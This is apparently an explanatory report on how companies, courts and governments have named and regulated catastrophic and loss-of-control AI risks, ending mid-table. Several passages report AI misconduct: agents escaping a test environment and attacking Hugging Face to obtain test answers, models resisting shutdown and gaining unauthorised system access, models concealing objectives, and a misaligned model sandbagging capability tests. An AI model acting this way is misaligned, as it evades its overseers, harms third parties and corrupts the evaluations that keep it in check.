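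The port could win without the warning. Courts ask what a reasonable company should have foreseen, so silence is no defence, and the port's lawyers could use research papers, emails and news reports to show that the risk was foreseeable. An admission makes this easier to prove and can increase the damages. California juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned as a boy in a Ford Pinto, after hearing evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was vulnerable. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

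Fear of liability can also be a reason to disclose risks, because a company can be liable for saying too little. A manufacturer generally has a duty to warn users about dangers that the manufacturer knows of, or should know of, and that users would not recognise. But a list of principles is a poor place for such a warning, since few users read it and the people harmed may not be customers. A lawyer worried about this duty would put the warning in the product's instructions.

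Companies can also face legal action for promising care that they don't deliver. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014 Snapchat settled the agency's charges that it had falsely promised messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them. California courts have applied the state's Unfair Competition Law to statements about a company's ethics. In the 1990s Nike publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist named Marc Kasky sued, alleging that the statements were false. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements could count as commercial speech, which has weaker protection under the US Constitution than political speech. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million.

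Investors can sue over misleading statements too, but courts usually dismiss claims about "puffery", meaning language too vague or optimistic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 for breaking the ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company because the code expressed aspirations, which his misconduct did not make false. Most AI principle lists are also vague and aspirational, which gives them much the same protection.

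### The same risk written three ways

Suppose the developer in the port example is publicly listed and is choosing among three sentences about its agents. The table shows the likely effect of each under US law.

| Wording | In the port's negligence case | If a customer claims deception | If an investor sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: "AI should always remain under human control." | Weak evidence that the developer foresaw the accident | Probably too vague to support a claim | Probably puffery, and no use as a warning |
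| Warning: "Our agents may escape our tests and attack other computers." | Strong evidence that it foresaw the accident | Little to complain of if the warning was accurate | Helps the developer, if the warning was specific and up to date |
| Promise: "We test every agent in a sealed network and monitor it at all times." | Evidence of the care the developer itself thought necessary | Possibly deceptive, if untrue | Possibly misleading, if managers knew it was untrue |

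An ideal is the legally safest wording, and most of the company lists used it. Step 4 on the scale requires both a named danger and a duty, so it combines the warning with the promise. That combination creates the most legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that the developer knew of the danger and falsely claimed to have dealt with it. Legal caution therefore explains fairly well why so many lists stopped at step 2.

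Fear of liability explains less well why no company included even a hedged promise about these risks. Lawyers often soften a promise instead of deleting it. In its 2018 list, Google promised to test AI in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", and to go ahead with a risky technology only "where we believe" that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. A sentence such as "We will seek to study how advanced systems might escape human control" would have exposed Google to little more legal risk than those two promises did.

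### What Microsoft and Alphabet told investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe the main factors that make their shares risky in their annual reports. A 1995 federal law also shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings. If the share price falls because of a danger the company had described, the company can argue that investors knew about it.

In August 2018 Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might be insufficient or biased. CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* reports that the company had never before described AI in such detail among its risk factors. Fox News' *As Trump signs EO on artificial intelligence, tech giants warn of danger* shows that Microsoft also expected damage to its brand if it sold AI that was controversial because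 of its effects on human rights, privacy or employment. Its principles of the same year called for AI that was fair, reliable and safe. Microsoft thus warned investors about much the same concerns that its public principles covered.

Alphabet followed in February 2019, eight months after Google published its principles. It warned that products using AI could create or worsen "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might hurt its brands and revenues. In its report that same month, Amazon mentioned AI only as one of several technologies for which it was unclear how the law applied. In its report for 2017, IBM claimed to be a leader in AI software and listed no risks from it.

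Microsoft's and Alphabet's warnings covered bias, privacy and reputation, like their principle lists, and left out loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. This counts against the legal explanation, since the companies' lawyers had a reason to include more risks in these filings. A defender of that explanation could reply, probably correctly, that companies need to disclose only material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and that in 2018 few investors cared about a disaster that experts expected decades later. But that means the companies left catastrophe out of their filings because it seemed remote, and the same judgment could explain its absence from their principles.

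A company can also lose the legal protection of a risk warning if it describes a danger as merely possible after it has happened. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of people. In April and July its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those statements, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

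### Extinction as a risk factor

The pressure to disclose is strongest when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue it over a material omission from its registration statement (Form S-1) without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the 1995 legal protection for forecasts does not apply. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted about 69,800 words in the section, more than four times as many as Meta's had.

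Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes further warnings that misaligned systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the damage from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic also warned that it might become less able to measure whether its models were aligned, because the models had become better at concealing their objectives.

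Some of these dangers had already appeared in a milder form. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist shutdown, and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If Anthropic had described such events only as possibilities, it would have run the same legal risk as Alphabet did with Google+.

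Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed by the company's candour. He complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, that Anthropic treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". A company can protect itself by listing a risk factor without saying how likely the danger is or what it will do about it. The warnings quoted here would reach only step 3 on the scale.

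Anthropic's filing shows that securities lawyers will accept a sentence about human extinction when they consider the risk material. It doesn't show what Microsoft or Google privately believed in 2018, because AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business and its models are far more capable than anything on sale then. Ortutay also notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, so its warnings may attract some investors as well as protect it from investor lawsuits.

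### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they accessed five customer datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

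California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of these may have been escapes that staff soon ended, which is less serious than being permanently unable to stop a system.

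As in the worked example, the state's case combines a warning with a promise. It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The warnings help the state argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, but the claim that OpenAI misled people depends mainly on the assurances and would be much weaker without them.

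California is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. Knowledge of a danger can decide nuisance cases too. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes in the first half of the twentieth century, because they or their predecessors had known it was dangerous. A lawyer reviewing a list of AI principles therefore has to consider how it might look in court decades later.

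The penalties are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Xinhua reports a maximum of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so even 10,000 violations would cost each of OpenAI's two entities $25 million. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other requests, that a judge order it to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

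### Executives' own warnings as evidence

Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups filed a more ambitious case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and developing AI that improves itself.

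The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consist largely of the companies' own words:

- Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.
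- Google DeepMind published a paper on harms from AGI that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg, who had called doomsday talk irresponsible in 2017, later wrote of "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence".

"Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the groups add. They also cite the passage about insurance from Anthropic's amended S-1, which the company had filed two days earlier. Anthropic had a legal duty to warn investors of serious risks, and its opponents used the warning as evidence that it was endangering everyone else. Company lawyers can't avoid this problem by confining such warnings to securities filings, because anyone can read them.

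Unlike California, the groups can use the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice they challenge cost them money or property, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that a medical association could qualify by spending its own resources to counter an insurer's policy. The groups must also persuade a judge that developing a technology can be unlawful before it has caused the catastrophe they fear, which is harder than showing that executives are worried.

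Both suits are at a very early stage, and their allegations are unproven. Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that no defendant had yet responded to the non-profits. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Would silence have protected anyone?

Lawsuits filed in 2026 show that a lawyer in 2016 or 2018 could reasonably have worried about publishing such warnings, though the suits came too late to influence the lists written then.

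Leaving the subject out of a principle list would still have given a company little protection. The statements that the non-profits quote at the start of their complaint come from interviews, blog posts, a technical paper and a securities filing, and similar material already existed when companies published their lists. Google's researchers had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and senior scientists at IBM had signed the Asilomar principles. A plaintiff could have used either to show that the danger was foreseeable. The omission would have helped somewhat, because a sentence approved by top management would have been more damaging than a researcher's signature, but the company's knowledge of the danger was already on record.

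IBM's 2017 text doesn't fit the legal explanation well. A lawyer worried about liability would have advised IBM to say nothing about independent agency in AI, but IBM predicted that its systems would never have it. The OpenAI Charter fits the explanation better. When OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, it was a non-profit with no outside shareholders and no commercial product, so there were fewer people who might sue it than might sue Google or Microsoft.

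The threat of lawsuits was also weaker outside the United States. German and Japanese courts do not award punitive damages, and they give plaintiffs much less access to a company's internal documents before trial. SAP and Sony still left catastrophic risk out of their principles, as their American competitors did. However, both also sold products and listed shares in the United States.

Timing probably made the legal danger seem smaller still. A company usually pays damages only after someone has suffered harm, and these harms seemed decades away. Extinction carries no legal risk, because nobody would be alive to sue. A lawyer would have had better reason to worry about a smaller disaster, such as a terrorist using the company's model to make a weapon.

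Fear of liability remains a plausible reason for some of the vague wording, but the case for it rests on lawyers' incentives rather than on direct evidence, such as an interview, a memoir or a marked-up draft showing that a lawyer struck catastrophic risk from a list. Such evidence would be hard to obtain even if it existed, because US law lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, including in court. This privilege belongs to the company, so a former employee could not freely reveal the advice either.

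## When did governments and intergovernmental bodies begin to name these risks?

Before 2021, most official bodies that mentioned these dangers set them aside, as the White House and the European Parliament did. From 2021, a few British and American officials began to treat them as problems that warranted some work. Heads of government included them in joint statements in late 2023, and since 2025 the law has required some large developers to address them.

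### Page 60 of a national strategy

Near the end of its *National AI Strategy* (September 2021, p. 60), the UK government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It told the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks and to check whether the government had enough technical expertise to judge them.

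Ministers asked nothing of developers and didn't explain how a non-aligned AGI might do harm, beyond mentioning "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world. Like the OpenAI Charter, the strategy falls between steps 3 and 4 of the scale because it contains a duty but describes the danger poorly.

### How a paragraph reached NIST, vanished and came back

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, provides the best test of whether inviting public comment leads to loss of control and catastrophic risk being included. Congress had told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST asked for public comments at each stage and published them alongside its drafts, so readers can follow a single paragraph from one draft to the next.

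In its first request for information, in July 2021, NIST asked what made AI risks hard to manage. Brown (2021), responding for the Future of Life Institute, cited the Asilomar principle on catastrophic and existential risks and asked NIST to apply it.

Some of his examples were much more ordinary. He argued that a video recommendation system could seriously affect society even if it radicalised only 0.1% of its users. On a platform with a billion users, that would be a million people. He also quoted a warning in 2020 White House guidance to federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". So American officials had already described misalignment, though the consequences they listed were for privacy, civil rights, security and safety, not mass deaths.

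NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) followed Brown's wording almost exactly. It changed his "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". It kept his call to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful AI systems but dropped the word "general". The subject entered an American government document because someone outside the government had supplied a usable paragraph, and officials removed its two most contentious terms.

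Support for the paragraph went beyond the AI safety community. CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* backed it and noted that the British government had recently taken a similar position. ACM USTPC, the American policy committee of a large professional computing association, also backed the paragraph but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough.

NIST nevertheless left the paragraph out of its first full draft in March 2022, for reasons that are unclear. The Future of Life Institute asked for its "re-incorporation". Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, called a discussion of catastrophic risks the most important thing missing. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. One of their arguments was that NIST's own 2012 guide to assessing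 security risks already had a category for a "catastrophic adverse effect". Using the word again would therefore not mean endorsing a fringe idea about AI.

The second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework added a mention of catastrophe to a passage on which risks to deal with first. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) quoted the sentence and urged NIST to keep it. Several of the same researchers had already written a supplement for organisations that wanted more help, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). It warned that some AI systems could have catastrophic consequences for whole societies.

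NIST kept the sentence in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published that January. It states that when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. This advice is stronger than anything in the 2021 paragraph. But the second draft had applied it to systems presenting "the highest risk", while the final version applies it to "unacceptable" risk. NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a developer could argue that its model falls below the threshold.

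Schuett and Anderljung had also asked NIST to add alignment with human values and intentions to its guiding principles, but NIST did not. The final framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, much like the headings of principle lists from 2018. It covers catastrophic risk in its procedure for ranking risks, but not in this list. The closest safety advice is to be able to shut down or modify a system that misbehaves, and it does not address the possibility that a system might resist.

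Open comment got catastrophic risk into NIST's framework, but only with help from the way NIST drafted it. The EU expert group had also invited comments, but its 52 members had to agree on a text. At NIST, agency staff wrote the framework and no commenter had to sign it, so nobody could threaten to walk out. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Only a handful are known to have pressed for the framework to cover catastrophic risk, but they did so in successive rounds of comment. NIST is now revising the framework, so their success may not last.

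### From a box in a white paper to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on regulating AI. It set out five principles for regulators: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest decisions. All five headings would have fit in a list of AI principles from 2018.

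A box much later in the paper describes a new central team that would monitor risks no single regulator covered. These included "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and the risk that AI would help someone cause a biological disaster. Ministers classed both as "high impact but low probability". The government thus accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence and gave the team the job of monitoring that danger, but did not include it in its principles.

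The tone changed on 30 October, when the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code offers "voluntary guidance" and asks companies developing the most advanced AI to pay attention to several specific dangers. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* quotes two of them: that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that models might begin "making copies of themselves". The second resembles wording that American companies had accepted in commitments to the White House that July.

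In the code, the G7 told companies to look for a list of dangers without estimating how likely they were. Information Age therefore went too far in calling the code a tacit endorsement of the view that AI might be as dangerous to humanity as nuclear war. In a shorter set of guiding principles published the same day, the governments told developers to identify and reduce risks but did not include the code's list of dangers.

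On the same day, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The capabilities used to define such models included "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Unlike the G7 code, the order was binding. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

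The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November, at a summit in England. Its signatories wrote of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which could come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China both signed (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*).

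In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. They only "encourage" these developers to be open about their plans to prevent misuse and problems of control. The text barely reaches step 4, but a company could ignore it without breaking any promise of its own.

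### Why 2023?

More capable chatbots are the most obvious cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. A minister who had thought of AI as software for sorting job applications could now hold a conversation with it, and the sceptics' 2016 argument that practical AI was narrow no longer worked.

Officials could still disagree with those who warned of the danger, but two public statements then made it harder to claim that experts found the idea absurd. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, one of the Berkeley researchers who had written to NIST, published a one-sentence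 statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

ChatGPT and the pause letter can only partly explain why governments named these risks, because officials had begun to write about them earlier. The British strategy and NIST's concept paper appeared about a year before ChatGPT, and the Berkeley researchers quoted NIST's sentence on catastrophic risk two months before ChatGPT's release. The British white paper came out a week after the pause letter, so the government can hardly have drafted its plan for a central risk team in response. The events of 2023 mainly made the subject more prominent, moving it from page 60 of a strategy to the opening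 paragraphs of a statement by heads of government.

The new texts also came from new bodies and meetings. In June 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", in charge of a taskforce on the most advanced models. It then held a summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as the safe development of frontier AI. As at Asilomar, the organisers had largely settled the subject when they sent out the invitations. A committee writing general principles can leave out catastrophic risk and still write about privacy and fairness, but the delegates at Bletchley would have had almost nothing left to write about.

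The Bletchley Declaration also named the danger in 2023 despite needing consensus. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had to accept the same text, which is harder than getting 52 experts to agree, since China and the United States disagree about so much else. Objections must have weakened since the 2019 dispute in Brussels. It helped that signing committed governments only to further talks, so even one that doubted the danger could accept that AI had the "potential" for catastrophe.

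### The old list, and two later summits

The OECD revised the most influential principle list, its own 2019 text, in May 2024, six months after many of the governments involved had signed the Bletchley Declaration. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This improves on a general promise of safety and would help with a malfunctioning model. But the OECD didn't mention AGI, catastrophe or the possibility that people might be unable to switch a system off, so the list remains at step 2.

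The same month, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further than Bletchley at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Within three weeks, some governments signed both this text and the OECD's list of principles, which omits that danger. Their beliefs can hardly have changed so fast. They seem to have treated the OECD's principles as a general text that needed only small updates, and the summits as the place to discuss extreme risks.

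Later summits also dropped the subject. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. About 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed the Paris statement, which is mostly about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and trust. It mentions the earlier summits but doesn't warn about catastrophe or loss of control. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. It mentions secure and trustworthy systems but doesn't warn about catastrophe or loss of control either.

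The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, for different reasons. Britain said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". France and India had signed at Bletchley, so the change is better evidence of what each host wanted to discuss than of what governments believed. The first full International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control, had appeared less than two weeks before the Paris meeting, so scientific evidence does not explain the change.

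| Text | Words closest to the danger | Who is supposed to act | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, national strategy (2021) | Non-aligned AGI | Officials, by assessing the risk | Between 3 and 4 |
| NIST, risk framework (January 2023) | Catastrophic risks | Any organisation that chooses to follow it, by stopping work | 4 |
| UK government, white paper (March 2023) | Existential risks from AGI | Officials, by monitoring the risk | 4, but 2 for its five principles |
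| G7, Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Self-copying models, help with weapons | Developers that choose to follow it, by testing and reducing risks | 4 |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Catastrophic harm, issues of control | Developers, with encouragement | 4, barely |
| OECD, revised principles (May 2024) | Overriding or decommissioning harmful systems | Everyone who develops or runs AI | 2 |
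| Paris statement (2025) | Safe and trustworthy AI | Nobody in particular | 2 |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Secure and trustworthy AI | Nobody in particular | 2 |

### From naming a danger to requiring action

Half of these texts reach step 4, but no company would have broken a law by ignoring any of them. The scale grades advice the same as a rule backed by a fine. For official texts, it also matters who has to act and what happens if they don't.

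The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission received a code of practice that explains how to do so and covers four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which it defines as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies that sign the code promise to analyse each risk before releasing a model and to release it only if they judge the risk acceptable.

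Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must obey the Act either way. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company still first decides for itself what counts as acceptable, but it now has to justify that decision to a regulator.

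The EU also produced the code differently from its 2019 guidelines. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, but independent chairs wrote the text and did not need everyone's agreement. Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, led the group on technical ways to reduce the risks. Another chair, Marietje Schaake, had proposed deleting the draft resolution's warning about control in 2016, when she was a member of the European Parliament. Her change of role fits the evidence from NIST that the subject is more likely to reach the final text when a few people write it and the rest can only comment.

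California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

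California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to address loss of control in a published framework. All eleven company lists from 2016 to 2018 left the subject out. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that state legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. That ban, the bill's strongest requirement, was dropped in negotiations with the governor, although the law still refers to the danger.

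China has given loss of control the most prominence but attached the weakest duty to it. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which added a principle on trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control" to the short list at the front. The committee had already warned in the first version, a year earlier, that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The new list is one of the few official principle lists to include the subject among its headings. The framework is guidance that recommends safeguards to developers and users, with no penalties of its own.

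### A compact without a text

Britain's government was one of the first to write about misaligned AGI, but the country still has no law on it. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

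On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes his reason for urgency, that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

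- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first aim nearly repeats the strongest line of the 2015 open letter, and nobody can yet guarantee it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute sent Burnham the day before his announcement, telling him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. A government that signed a promise of permanent control would be promising more than its own experts could deliver, unless the compact also said what a developer must do when it cannot show that it has control.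 NIST's framework advises organisations to stop in that situation, but Burnham's four aims do not address it.

China called for AI to remain "under human control" in a governance initiative it announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Governments may find it easy to agree on that principle, but agreeing on inspections and incident reports would be much harder. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

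Unlike in 2019, the G20 also has no existing text to endorse, so its members would have to negotiate a contested subject from scratch. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. As of early December 2026, there is no agreed text to place on the scale.

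## When did companies begin to name these risks, and in which documents?

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have testers attack new models before release to find faults, a practice called red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself. Self-copying can lead to a loss of control, so the companies had promised to test for part of that risk.

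The companies limited the promise to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, so it did not cover any model their customers were already using. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, which had said in 2017 that its systems would not gain independent agency.

A technical paper that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described an outside group's test of whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The group, which later became METR, found GPT-4 ineffective at this. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews what companies claim about them.

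### From promises to procedures

According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. It defined catastrophic risk as devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covered both people misusing models and models acting on their own. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, an idea it took from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities.

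OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which tracked risks from cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly included existential risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, around the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company would state the level at which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

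Most of the largest signatories met the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. Four more companies had signed by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Six of the other eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining two were Samsung, which had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices but published no framework for severe risks.

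### How a capability threshold works

Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would make the developer's ordinary precautions inadequate. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice (someone with only basic training in a relevant subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. The assistance is counterfactual because OpenAI compares it with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common.

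In a hypothetical test, twenty novices with a 2021 search engine complete an average of two of the ten hardest steps in a laboratory procedure, and another twenty complete an average of six with the model's help. The threshold contains no number, so OpenAI's staff must decide whether the four extra steps are "meaningful". If they decide the steps are, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases the model and must protect it from theft during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

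OpenAI's models approached its "High" threshold for biological risk over about a year. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts plan the production of known threats, and later described its deep research model as close to being able to help novices. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached "High" and added safeguards, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

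Thresholds for loss of control are harder to test. Google DeepMind's framework includes one for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out their undermining human control. Unlike a volunteer in a laboratory trial, a misaligned model might have a reason to fail on purpose, if a good result would lead its developer to restrain it.

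Some thresholds are also very lenient. In its August 2025 framework, xAI used a test of honesty under pressure as a measure of loss of control and accepted any dishonesty rate below 50%.

### Which frameworks cover loss of control?

METR listed the dangers that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. The table sorts the frameworks by how they treat loss of control. "Indirectly" means that a framework covers automated AI research or advanced autonomy, either of which could lead to a loss of control. But a developer can measure how well a model does research without asking whether it would resist correction.

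| Framework | Loss of control or misalignment | Other main dangers |
|---|---|---|
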